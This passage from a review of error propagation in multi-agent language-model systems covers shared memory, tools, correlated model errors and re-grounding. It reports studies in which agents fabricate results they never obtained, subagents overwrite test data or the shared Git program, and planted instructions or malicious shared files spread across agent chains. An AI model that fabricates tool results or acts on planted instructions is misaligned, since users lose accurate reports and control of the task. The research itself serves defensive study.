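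Some of the losses probably have little to do with errors. Kim and colleagues gave every design the same total computing budget, so each agent in a team had less than an agent working alone. In the crafting task, the teams used part of it on needless steps, such as assigning one agent to look up a recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see.

### Why some errors spread and others disappear

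The experiments' results differ partly because they used different kinds of errors. An agent has nothing to object to in a meaningless codeword, whereas a bare false statement is easier to reject. When Xie and colleagues inserted a false statement as an ordinary message, it affected the final product in fewer than 12 percent of runs for nearly all combinations of framework and task. Claims that the team had worded to look legitimate usually did affect the final product. The altered facts in the experiments by Yu and colleagues were probably hard to spot too, since the language model that altered them had instructions to keep its changes small and fluent.

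How far an error spreads also depends on what else the agents can consult. In the chains that Jamshidi and colleagues studied, every agent saw the original request, which is a form of re-grounding (examined in a later section). The topics were also familiar, so an agent could compare an earlier answer with what its own model had learned in training. Such checks are much harder when the error is in the source itself. If a company's only sales report gives the wrong figure for March, an agent that rereads it will find the same wrong figure.

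Agents also need to know something about the subject to correct one another. Photosynthesis had the lowest average hallucination score of the ten topics, at 0.27, and a factual accuracy of 91 percent. Black holes had the highest score, at 0.49, and an accuracy of 59 percent. Companies often use agents on private documents that no model has seen in training, where agents may find it even harder to correct one another.

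The studies also measure different things. The contagion experiments count a claim as spreading when agents repeat it or rely on it, even if it has little effect on the final result. A question-answering test scores only the final answer, so it misses errors that spread among the agents but didn't affect that answer. The same system could therefore do badly on the first measure and well on the second. All of these agents ran on models much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026, which may be better at noticing errors.

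Experiments with planted errors are also limited because they measure how much damage an error does but not how often such errors occur. In the results of Yu and colleagues, an error in the shared input reduced accuracy roughly seven times as much as an error in one agent's input. But a workflow may have many private inputs and only one shared document. If seven agents each had a private source as likely to be wrong as the shared one, and the losses added up, the private errors would reduce accuracy about as much overall as the shared ones.

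## How errors persist in memory that agents share

Agents' messages normally disappear when a run ends, along with any errors in them, but records in a memory store remain. Suppose a shop's agent misreads the 30-day returns policy and records that customers have 60 days to return an item. A month later, another agent retrieves the record, promises a customer 60 days and saves a note about the promise. A third agent that retrieves both records may mistake the second for independent confirmation of the first.

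Shared memory creates a loop. An agent writes a record, the store keeps it, a later search retrieves it into an agent's context, and that agent's answer becomes a new record. A wrong record can therefore outlive the agent that wrote it and reach agents that never exchanged a message with that agent. It can also appear to be supported by records derived from it. Correcting the original record leaves those derived records unchanged, so the note about the customer would still contain the 60-day figure. As with rollback in conventional programs, a full repair has to undo everything that depended on the error.

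### From a stored error to a wrong answer

*MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traced wrong answers about long conversations to the earliest step that failed. When the conversation contained the right answer but the system gave a wrong one, retrieval was at fault in 64 percent of cases, because the search missed the useful record or ranked it too low. When the conversation didn't contain enough information but the system answered anyway, about 98 percent of the errors began when the system wrote an unsupported or overly general claim to memory. For example, a note that a friend felt better after taking ibuprofen might become a record that ibuprofen is effective for headaches, with no mention that it can trigger asthma symptoms.

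The MemGuard system keeps facts, events and rules of behavior in separate stores, so that an anecdote can't overwrite a medical warning. It reached 89.5 percent accuracy on a test of avoiding false answers from memory, a reported 28 percent improvement. The separation keeps the system from confusing different kinds of record, but it can still store a false fact among the other facts.

*MemDoctor* (2026) measured the damage from such records by altering values in an agent's memory. This raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points compared with control edits, and 97 percent of the wrong answers cited the altered record. The increase was 68 points when the store held no other evidence, but 10 points when other records or saved images still supported the right answer. When the model had to diagnose the failure without feedback, it found nothing wrong in two thirds of cases.

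Other evidence protects an agent from an error in shared memory only if that evidence doesn't repeat the error. This protection weakens as agents fill the memory with answers based on what they retrieved from it.

### An agent that reads its own answers

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, measured what happens when an agent keeps writing to the store it reads from. Each run concerned one invented fact, such as a company's quarterly revenue. In the main test, the store began with ten records. One gave the true figure, and nine gave a figure with one wrong digit. At each of 150 steps, the program drew eight records at random, asked the agent for the figure and added the answer to the store. The prompt didn't warn the agent that records might be wrong.

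The append-only store never deleted or overwrote records. It grew to 160 records, including the original true one, so the share of false records could never exceed 159/160, or 99.4 percent.

Most runs ended with the shared memory near one extreme. In 220 runs with five models of 8 to 27 billion parameters, 173 shared memories ended mostly false, 39 ended at most 31 percent false, and 8 ended in between. The average false share was 79 percent, but only 18 runs ended within ten percentage points of it.

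Larger commercial models did no better. All 20 stores ended up mostly false with Claude Sonnet 4.5, as did 14 of 20 with GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues had predicted that fewer than half would across both models. Both are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026.

The true record stays in an append-only store but becomes hard to find. If one record in 160 is true, a random draw of eight includes it only 5 percent of the time. In a separate test with stores that were 90 percent false, Gemma 3 27B gave the true figure in 19 percent of single attempts. With eight attempts per question, it gave the true figure at least once for 63 percent of questions, but an agent with eight conflicting answers has no obvious way to tell which is right.

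### Why runs end mostly true or mostly false

Chen and colleagues describe each model by its copy function, γ(φ), which is the probability that the agent writes a false value when a share φ of the retrieved records is false. For Gemma 3 27B in the main test, this probability was 10 percent when six of the eight retrieved records were false, 93 percent when seven were, and 100 percent when all eight were.

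Because the rise is so steep, the first answer strongly affects the ones that follow. The agent initially sees seven or eight false records, so it writes a false one about 94 percent of the time. If it does, the next answer has a 95 percent chance of being false. If it writes the true figure instead, it will often see only six false records at the next step, and the chance of a false answer drops to 51 percent. Each answer, true or false, makes another of the same kind more likely.

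Simulations support this explanation. When the team replaced the model with a program that wrote the false value 30 percent of the time, regardless of what it retrieved, 113 of 300 runs ended with a false share between 35 and 50 percent. Runs with real models rarely ended in that range. In 12 of the first 15 runs, the direction of the false share after a few steps matched the final outcome.

Feedback may not be the whole explanation, though. With Gemma 3 27B, the memory also ended mostly false in 10 of 20 runs that began with one false record in ten. In the main test, the model had copied the false figure only 3 percent of the time when one retrieved record in eight was false. At that rate, almost none of the 20 runs should have ended mostly false.

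The averages probably hide large differences between the invented facts. In the main test, the choice of fact and false figure accounted for about 58 percent of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of model for only 6 percent. The copying rates for mostly true stores also come mainly from runs that had already recovered. For some facts, the agent may favor the false figure almost regardless of what the store contains.

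### When a rare error grows

The copy function also gives a condition for a rare error to spread. If a small share f of the records is false, a draw of eight records includes a false one with probability of about 8f. If the agent copies a single false record with probability γ, its answer is false with probability of about 8fγ. The false share tends to grow if 8fγ is greater than f, that is, if γ exceeds 1/8. For k retrieved records, the critical value is 1/k. Retrieving more records therefore lowers the copying rate at which an error can spread, because each answer is more likely to draw on a false record.

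Chen and colleagues tested this condition with two small models and 36 real facts about capital cities, using stores that started 10 percent false. The condition correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs. However, the false share fell in most runs. About 19 stores ended mostly false, so predicting a decline every time would have been right in as many as 341 runs. The team also measured the copying rate in the same runs whose direction it predicted. An agent that copied an early error raised both the measured rate and the false share, so the result is weak evidence that the condition can forecast new runs.

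The agents' own knowledge of real facts made them less likely to repeat false records. When all eight retrieved records were false, the agents repeated the falsehood 71 percent of the time for the capitals they knew least well, 41 percent for those they knew best, and always for invented facts. Even when nine of the ten starting records named the wrong capital, only about 17 percent of the memory stores ended up mostly false. A company's private records are probably closer to the invented facts.

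### Why early checks are worth more

In another test, the program wrote the true figure at 15 of the 150 steps, as if someone had checked the answer. The stores again started 90 percent false:

| When the 15 checks took place | Runs that ended mostly false |
|---|---|
| At the start | 20% |
| Evenly spaced | 33% |
| At the end | 40% |
| No checks | 47% |

Adding a true record reduces the share of false records more when the store is small. Suppose 15 checks add 15 true records. At the start, when nine of the store's ten records are false, the checks reduce the false share from 90 percent to 36 percent (nine of 25). At the end, after the agent has written only falsehoods and 144 of 145 records are false, the same checks reduce it from 99 percent to 90 percent (144 of 160).

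Each percentage in the table comes from only 15 runs, so neighboring rows differ by only one or two runs. But the order was the same in a larger experiment with 220 runs per schedule and 45, 75 or 120 checks. A team that can verify only a few records should therefore start with the first ones. This advice may not hold for a store that discards old records, since it would eventually discard the verified ones.

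### Ranked searches and many writers

Most real memory systems rank records by how closely their text matches the question, rather than drawing them at random. When Chen and colleagues switched to such a ranking, the share of runs that ended with mostly false records fell from 53 to 3 percent for stores that started 10 percent false. For stores that started 90 percent false, it rose from 93 to 100 percent. The search kept returning the same records, so the version that was more common at the start stayed in the majority. Ranking couldn't favor the true figure, because the question contained no clue about which figure was right.

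All of these runs also used one agent with its own store. With more agents writing, a store would pass through its important early period sooner. If each agent writes one record a minute, ten agents add 150 records in 15 minutes instead of the two and a half hours one agent would need, and an hourly check would come too late. Agents that use different models might copy errors at different rates, which the experiments didn't test.

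When several agents write to the same memory, they can also create errors that a single agent can't. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that shared memory has the same problems as a database that is kept in several copies and that programs can read and write at the same time. Suppose one agent reads a price of $10, another updates it to $12, and the first then saves a quote based on $10. Both agents copied their figures correctly, but the quote is wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that it may be unclear which agent is responsible for a record. An access rule can stop one agent from overwriting another's work, but it may not stop that agent from adding a new record that contradicts the old one. The paper also cites an experiment in which malicious content in shared files reached 60 to 80 percent of agents over up to eight handoffs.

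*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes four controls for shared memory: limit who can read each record, mark outdated records as inactive, track where records came from, and regulate how they move between groups of agents. Limiting who can read a record confines an error to fewer agents, much as a fault-containment region confines a fault. Marking old records as inactive keeps them from outweighing a correction. But a newer record can be wrong, so this control could also deactivate a correct record and leave a mistaken one active.

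### Checking records before storing them

An admission check decides whether a new record may enter the store. The one in *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) has a language model rate how strongly a reference text supports a proposed fact, from 0 to 1. The model rates each fact five times, and the fact is stored only if the average is at least 0.7. The whole check takes about a third of a second per fact.

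In each test, half of the proposed facts were false. With short invented texts as sources, the check reduced the share of stored facts that were false from 50 to 1.2 percent and kept all the true ones. Zhang and Li acknowledge that this test was easy. The sources were unambiguous, one family of models both wrote and checked the facts, and some of the false ones included the words "which is incorrect".

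The check performed worse on real conversations. In one test with 50 true and 50 false facts, the reported rates imply that it blocked about 35 of the false facts but also 21 of the true ones, so 34 percent of the stored facts were false. Many of the true facts in this test were only implied in the conversation or spread over several messages. In another test, the facts were personal details that speakers had stated outright. The check blocked 19 of 41 false facts and only 3 of 41 true ones, leaving 37 percent of the stored facts false.

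Chen and colleagues tested a simpler check, which stores an answer only if it agrees with the majority of the retrieved records. The check helped or made no difference in all five models when 10 percent of the stored records were false at the start, but it made things worse when 90 percent were. In a repeat with three models, the average final share of false records ranged from 73 to 93 percent across the models without the check, and was above 99 percent for all three with it, because the check rejected correct answers that might have helped the store recover.

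One possible explanation is that ConsistencyGate consults the original source, while the majority check consults records that may already be wrong. This fits the test with invented texts but not the tests with real conversations. There, ConsistencyGate searched the memory for supporting records, and Zhang and Li had placed the correct facts in it beforehand:

| Test | What the check consulted | Was the reference right? | Effect |
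|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Li, invented texts | Original source | Yes | False share fell from 50% to 1.2% |
| Zhang and Li, real conversations | Existing records | Yes, for the tested facts | False share fell from 50% to 34% or 37% |
| Chen and colleagues, 10% false at start | Existing records | Mostly | Helped or made no difference |
| Chen and colleagues, 90% false at start | Existing records | Mostly not | Nearly every record became false |

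The accuracy of the reference explains these results better than whether it is a source or a set of records. The comparison isn't conclusive, because one check scores support and the other takes a majority vote. A better experiment would run the same check on the same facts with both kinds of reference, and vary whether each is mostly right or mostly wrong.

Agents can't change a source by writing to memory, which gives it an important advantage over existing records. Those records can start out mostly right and become mostly wrong as errors accumulate, and a majority check will then preserve the errors. But if the source itself is wrong, its errors will pass a check against it.

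A majority check can also reject a correct update. If a customer moves, five records of the old address will outvote the first record of the new one.

### When every record passes inspection

A record can also influence agents through its tone, which fact-checking does not cover. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) simulated 200 matched pairs of online discussions. The first agent to reply was hostile in one discussion of each pair and constructive in the other. The other agents had the same neutral instructions in both, and they read a running summary of the discussion along with the message they were answering.

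Every summary passed a toxicity filter that scored text from 0 to 1 and flagged anything at 0.5 or above. Yet the toxicity of the replies averaged 0.141 after a hostile start and 0.001 after a constructive one. Part of this difference came from the message each agent was answering, but the gap was still 0.097 when the agents saw only the summary. A summary can leave out the insults but still describe the discussion as a heated conflict, which may prompt more hostility.

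With GPT-4o mini, cleaning up hostile messages before storing and summarizing them reduced the gap from 0.14 to 0.0006 or less. Cleaning or blocking the finished summaries left a gap of about 0.09 to 0.10. These results favor early cleaning, but they don't show that timing alone made the difference, because early cleaning also changed the messages that agents read directly. With Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was only about 0.015 even without cleaning.

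Liu (2026), in *Memory Contagion*, tested whether a biased evaluator's preferences can pass through memory in a similar way. One agent wrote four answers to each of up to 20 questions, and an evaluator that favored long answers chose which to store. A second agent then used the stored answers when answering new questions. Liu measured the distance between its results and those obtained with a store filled by an unbiased evaluator. The distance is zero when the two sets of results score the same.

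The distance was 13.2 for DeepSeek V4-Chat, so the preference for length carried over. It fell to 2.0 when a language model merged and summarized the stored answers. Summarizing weakened this bias, but in the discussions it hid hostility from the filter. For DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the distance was zero, though Liu tested the Claude model only once. A preference for answers that cite authorities didn't carry over in any of 15 controlled runs. The paper's abstract gives a distance of 11.45 for this preference, but that figure comes from a single run that Liu could not reproduce.

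This kind of contagion depends on the model and the bias, and the experiment is too small to show how common it is. Where it occurs, a fact check won't stop it, because every stored answer may be true.

### When provenance labels help

A provenance label shows where a record came from. Chen and colleagues found that such labels reduced errors in only two of five models when 90 percent of the records in a store were false at the start, although the team had expected a reduction. One model's copying rate fell from 80 to 22 percent, while another's rose from 31 to 58 percent.

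The team then compared labels that matched the truth, random labels and misleading ones. Accurate labels gave the lowest share of false records in all five models. With random labels, the stores ended 86 percent false on average, closer to the result with misleading labels than with accurate ones. Labeling a record as written by an agent is therefore useful only if agents' records are wrong more or less often than others. Knowing the origin of records didn't help in these stores because the agent's answers were about as reliable as the records it had read.

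Labels could also show which records depend on one another, a use that Chen and colleagues didn't test. In the returns example, the note about the customer could name the original policy record as its source. A program could then count the two as one piece of evidence for the 60-day figure and find the note when someone corrects the policy. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* describes a store that tracks each record's chain of sources. But an agent often reads several records before it writes one answer, and it may not be clear which ones it used. If the label lists every record the agent read, correcting one could flag many answers that never used it, and if the label lists too few, some copies of the error will remain.

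## Errors from tools and models that agents share

Agents that exchange no messages and share no memory can still fail together. Suppose five such agents convert a price with the same currency tool. If the tool returns last month's exchange rate, all five reports contain the same wrong price, and their agreement makes that price look reliable. The tool is a common cause of failure, as is a laser that drives many qubits.

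Agents may also share a search index, a database, a set of files or the language model itself. Many systems have a shared tool registry, which links each tool's name to the program that runs when an agent calls it. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) describes how one agent's change to a registry can cause an error in another agent's work. One agent sets up a date-formatting tool to put the year first. Another agent later calls the tool by name and expects the month first, so its analysis goes wrong, but the log shows only a successful call.

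### A chain of four agents

Wang tested a chain of four agents: a planner, an executor, a specialist and a validator. All ran on GPT-4o-mini, but each had its own instructions and context. Only the planner received planted content, such as a false fact or an instruction to always recommend Python. Another language model judged whether each agent's output reflected this content.

The experiment had 300 runs, 100 for each row of the table. One kind of check compared outputs with clean references from before the contamination, and the other looked for anomalies:

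| Check between agents | At least one agent affected | All four affected | Final output affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 39% | 75% |
| Comparison with clean references | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Anomaly detector | 60% | 0% | 4% |

Without checks, the planted content appeared in 40 percent of the planner's outputs, then in 47, 72 and 75 percent of the outputs at the next three stages. Wang describes this as amplification, but much of the increase seems to come from content that took longer to appear. In 39 of the 40 runs where the planner's output was visibly affected, all three later outputs were too. In another 38 runs, the content appeared only after the planner stage. A preference for Python, for instance, may not show until an agent has to choose a programming language. Inspecting only the planner's output would have missed almost half of the affected runs.

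The comparison with clean references kept the final output clean in every run, but it requires knowing what a clean output looks like, which is rarely possible for a new task. Wang therefore treats the result as an upper bound. All the percentages also depend heavily on the choice of scenarios, because each set of 100 runs used only five scenarios, with 20 variations of each.

The planted content could have traveled through the registry, tool results or messages, and the data don't separate these routes. In another of Wang's tests, contamination disappeared when the researcher turned off registration by name. But this also removed the means of planting the content, so the test doesn't show how much contamination the registry carries compared with messages. A better test would give each agent its own copy of the registry and leave the messages unchanged, then do the reverse.

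### Shared files

Coding agents often work on the same files at the same time. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code. Some subagents made conflicting changes to shared files, and one replaced data that a test relied on. Another replaced the shared copy of Git, the program that records changes to code, and later calls to Git ran the replacement.

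On 100 small repair tasks, allowing parallel subagents lowered Claude Code's success rate from 83 to 59 percent and Kimi Code's from 77 to 59 percent. Codex stayed at 71 percent. These figures reflect all the effects of working in parallel, so they don't show how much of the drop came from shared files.

Communication doesn't reliably prevent such conflicts. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) found that agents sometimes agreed on a correct design and still failed, for example because each left the merging to the other. In 58 percent of the failures that the paper classes as contradictory, each agent's half passed its own tests, but no combination of the two passed the joint tests. In 98 percent of these cases, Git couldn't combine the two versions automatically. Such a merge conflict produces an error message, but a replaced program may run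 without one.

### Tools that return plausible wrong answers

An agent can react when a tool times out or reports an error, but a silent error, a wrong value in the usual format, is harder to react to. *Tools Fail* (2024) studied silent errors with a broken calculator, but they also occur in real services. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) examined 15 public research APIs and found that 11 gave a normal-looking response to at least one plausible mistake in a request. Some ignored a misnamed filter, so a request for one year's records could return records from every year.

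Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how often agents notice tool faults. Six models worked through 24 tasks, and the software between the agent and its tools introduced one fault per run. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91 percent of runs when the tool reported an error, but in only 59 percent when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 27 percent of runs when the call had worked. If agents reported problems at that same rate when they had not noticed a fault, they noticed about 88 percent of the reported errors and 44 percent of the wrong values.

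Agents detected timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters at rates within one percentage point of each other, although these faults require different responses. Agents seem to react more to the error message than to the content of the result. Models with extended reasoning had a detection rate 9 percentage points lower than their counterparts without it. Telling agents to check every result made no measurable difference in the one pair of models Kraishan tested this way.

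Newer models did no better in a harder test. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on e-commerce tasks. In one example, a user mainly watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain, and a tool lists the user's interest as "blockchain". The team paused recorded workflows at 167 points and gave each model the right value, an obvious failure or a plausible wrong value. The ranges cover the ten models:

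| What the tool returned | Model noticed a problem | Task succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Right value | – | 72–83% |
| Obvious failure | 47–59% | 51–56% |
| Plausible wrong value | 21–34% | 28–40% |

Zhang's team counted an error as noticed only if the model did something about it, which partly explains why these rates are lower than Kraishan's.

Every task was recoverable because calling the tool again gave access to reliable data, but the models called it again in only 147 of up to 1,670 runs with a silent error. Even when a model detected a problem and repeated the call, it failed the task about a third of the time. Some models obtained usable data and then replaced it with their own assumptions. An instruction to question every tool result made three models detect more errors, but it improved their success rates only modestly or not at all.

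Warning an agent about a specific suspect value isn't enough either. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, agents still answered wrongly 70 percent of the time after such a warning. Explicitly allowing the answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18 percent, and withholding the value reduced it to 1.7 percent. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that 6 to 26 percent of runs with a tool fault ended with the agent confidently stating a result it had never obtained. These fabrications began when the agent first accepted the bad data, before it tried to recover.

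Adding agents gives little protection when most of them miss a wrong value, as with an error in a shared document. Agents that run on the same model are also likely to miss the same errors.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Using different models for different agents should make their mistakes more independent, but those mistakes can still overlap more than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

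Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the team accounted for company.

Assuming that models choose among wrong options at random underestimates how often they would agree by chance, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore calculates chance agreement separately for each question, based on how strongly each wrong option attracts models. Mistakes in the answer key could also exaggerate how often accurate models share errors, since they would all choose the correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

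In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better and calculated the correlation between their errors. This correlation is 0 for independent judges and 1 for judges that always err together. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

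The team converts such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges. For n judges with average correlation ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Three judges with a correlation of ρ = 0.56 are equivalent to 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this number above 1/0.56, or about 1.8. The formula describes how much the judges' average error rate varies, so it doesn't directly predict the accuracy of a vote.

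Choosing models from different companies didn't lower the correlation in this study. Among six leading models, the correlation was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation between leading models and much smaller ones was only 0.07. When Hossain's team adjusted for each question's difficulty, as measured by the smaller models, the correlation among leading models barely changed on the main dataset. Shared difficulty doesn't seem to explain most of that correlation, although questions that are hard only for strong models could still contribute.

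Correlations between pairs can understate how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2 percent), about two and a half times the rate predicted from their pairwise correlations. Any system that selects one of the models' answers, by vote or otherwise, can therefore be right on at most 94.8 percent of these problems. With only 17 such failures, the true rate of shared failure could be from 3 to 8 percent.

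A majority vote can be wrong even when at least one model answers correctly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. Models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

Models also make correlated errors on questions without fixed options. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human figures come from earlier research, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

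### Checking agents that run on the same model

A checking agent is useful only if it rejects wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose an agent is right 60 percent of the time and its checker accepts 90 percent of the right answers. If the checker accepts 30 percent of the wrong answers, 82 percent of the accepted answers are right. If it accepts 80 percent of the wrong answers, only 63 percent of the accepted answers are right, barely more than the 60 percent without a checker.

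*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared the gains from checking answers across 37 models and nine sets of problems. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking those of a different model family. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. Training in reasoning made models better at checking other families but worse at checking themselves. These models may already check their work while solving a problem, so a second check would add little. Mathematics and logic puzzles were easier to check than questions that depend on factual knowledge.

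In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models showed this bias even without being told which model had written each answer. Six models judged wrong answers to medical image questions in a fresh context, and they were more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models, even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each checker was. *PROVE* (2026), also on medical images, found that every model it compared as a checker performed worst on its own answers.

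A clean context helps when the error came from the context. In Wang's tests, asking a model to check itself in the contaminated context left contamination unchanged in GPT-4o-mini and raised it from 70 to 80 percent in Claude Sonnet 4. In a separate test of eight models, checking in a clean context reduced contamination by 20 to 79 percent. But a clean context can't remove a misconception that the model learned in training.

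Switching to another leading model may not remove it either. Suppose a worker and a checker each misjudge 8 percent of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.6 percent of cases. With the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured, both are wrong in about 4.8 percent, so the checker misses 60 percent of the worker's errors.

A weaker model's errors are more independent of the worker's, but also more frequent. The smaller models in that study were wrong about 34 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.07, such a checker would miss about 45 percent of the worker's errors. It would also wrongly object in about 30 percent of all cases, compared with 3 percent for the stronger checker, and someone would have to settle those false alarms.

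A checker that runs on a different model can still repeat a tool's error if it calls the same tool. Unlike in Zhang's tests, a second call may return the same wrong value, so the checker needs a separate source for that value.

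## Limiting the spread of errors in agent pipelines

An agent that sees only another agent's report can't tell whether the report matches its source. Re-grounding means giving the later agent the original task or source as well, so that it can notice a mistake in the report or work from the original instead.

### Giving later agents the original problem

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, tested re-grounding in a strict pipeline, where each agent after the first sees only the previous agent's output. The first of the four agents extracts the facts from a mathematical word problem, the second sets up the calculation, the third carries it out, and the fourth formats the answer. In the faulty runs, the first agent's message always contained a bogus step and a wrong answer. With full re-grounding, the other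 three agents also received the original problem. The table shows the percentage of 120 problems that each model solved:

| Model | One direct call | Strict pipeline, no fault | Strict pipeline, fault | Re-grounded, fault | Re-grounded, no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83 | 57 | 21 | 60 | 87 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82 | 69 | 20 | 58 | 81 |
| Phi-4 | 78 | 83 | 19 | 58 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 | 20 | 13 | 37 | 38 |

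The fault cut accuracy to about 20 percent for the first three models, and re-grounding brought it back to nearly 60 percent. Llama's strict pipeline failed on most problems even without the fault, so it provides little evidence about recovery.

Re-grounding can raise accuracy even without a fault, because it restores information that a strict pipeline loses when an agent leaves something out of its message. With Qwen3-14B, re-grounding raised accuracy by 39 percentage points with the fault and by 30 points without it, so not all of the gain came from correcting the fault. With Phi-4, it made almost no difference without the fault, so nearly all of the 39-point gain with the fault came from correcting it.

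A longer prompt might help for reasons unrelated to its content. To test this, the team replaced every word of the problem with a blank, which kept the prompts about the same length. Accuracy under the fault was then 14 to 20 percent, about the same as in the strict pipeline. Accuracy rose as the team restored more words. With Qwen3-14B, it was 19 percent with no words visible, 38 percent with half and 60 percent with all.

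Re-grounding adds few tokens (the word fragments that language models process) when the original is short. The strict pipeline with Qwen3-14B used about 918 tokens per problem. Giving the problem to the second agent added about 60 tokens and raised accuracy under the fault from 21 to 53 percent. Giving it to the third agent as well raised accuracy to 60 percent, and giving it to the fourth brought no further gain. Re-grounding the agent that receives the faulty message therefore helps most. Repeating a 200-page contract for every agent would add far more tokens.

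Many agent frameworks pass on the conversation so far. In another test, each agent received everything that earlier agents had written, but not the original problem. This history gave no protection, because it included the faulty message and nothing to check it against. Restoring the problem raised accuracy under the fault with all four models. When agents had the problem, adding the history made no detectable difference with three models and lowered accuracy by 7.5 points with Llama.

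### What re-grounding lets through

Re-grounded agents may still follow a wrong message. With Phi-4, replacing the faulty message with an uninformative line raised the re-grounded pipeline's accuracy from 58 to 79 percent. The later agents did better with the problem alone than when they also saw a wrong answer. The replacement also helped Llama but made no clear difference to the two Qwen models.

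An agent that has the original may still be unable to use it. On a logical deduction task, re-grounding raised Phi-4's accuracy under the fault from 30 to 93 percent. On a grid-navigation task, the fault cut Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 100 to 2.5 percent, and re-grounding raised it only to 22.5 percent.

An error in the last step also reaches the output because no later agent can correct it, as in von Neumann's rule about the final component. When the team moved the fault to the fourth agent of the strict pipeline, Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell to 1.7 percent. Re-grounding also can't remove an error in the source.

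An agent that inspects other agents' work needs to see the original problem. An inspector that could see it raised accuracy under the fault by 28 to 61 points, depending on the model. Without the problem, the inspector didn't change any outcomes with either Qwen model. When the pipeline had no fault, an inspector that couldn't see the problem lowered accuracy by 19 points with Phi-4 and 13 points with Llama, because it replaced correct answers with wrong ones.

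### One call instead of a pipeline

Even without a planted fault, most of these pipelines did no better than one direct call to the same model. The strict pipeline scored 13 to 32 points lower than the direct call with three of the four models, and its small lead with Phi-4 could be due to chance. A three-stage version roughly matched the direct call with all four models. The fully re-grounded pipeline did too, except with Llama, where it scored 13 points lower.

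The problems were short, the models were fairly small, and the researchers had turned off the models' extended reasoning. A model that can solve the whole problem at once gains little from dividing it up, and every handoff can lose information. But a single call isn't always possible, because a task may involve more text than fits in one context or require tools that only some of the agents are allowed to use.

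### What an extra tier costs

Subagents can read material and send summaries to the orchestrator so that it doesn't have to read everything itself. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026) argues that the main value of subagents is keeping material out of the orchestrator's context, more than saving time.

Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, models this trade-off. A task requires N findings, such as facts or test results. In a one-tier system, a single agent reads all N. In a two-tier system with 100 findings, ten subagents read ten each and the orchestrator reads their ten summaries. The model predicts that the number of findings that reach the final answer is

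C^k μ^(k−1) N^(1−δ),

where k is the number of tiers, C is the chance that an agent carries forward a single finding it has just read, μ is the chance that a subagent understands its instructions, and δ describes how crowding makes an agent overlook things.

The three constants come from records of real agents. Agents mentioned the result in their next turn after 57 percent of the 550 searches that returned exactly one result, so C is about 0.57. In 1,012 records of multi-agent runs, about one in 16 sets of instructions led to work that missed its purpose, which gives μ = 0.94. Research agents that found four times as many sources used only about 2.3 times as many, and a more detailed analysis put δ at 0.34.

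An extra tier does not reduce the losses from crowding, because each agent overlooks fewer items but each finding must pass through two agents. With 100 items in one context, a finding has a 100^(−0.34), or about 21 percent, chance of not being lost to crowding. With ten items in each context, the chance is 10^(−0.34), or 46 percent, at each tier, which is again 21 percent over both tiers. The extra tier also adds one more summary and one more set of instructions, which leaves 0.57 × 0.94, or about 54 percent, of what the system would otherwise deliver. With 100 findings, the model predicts that about 12 reach the answer in a one-tier system and about six in a two-tier system.

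The real loss may well be smaller, because the measurement of C counts a search result as lost even if the agent didn't need it, and a subagent's report probably gets more attention than a search result. The estimate of μ depends mostly on a single agent framework.

### What an extra tier protects

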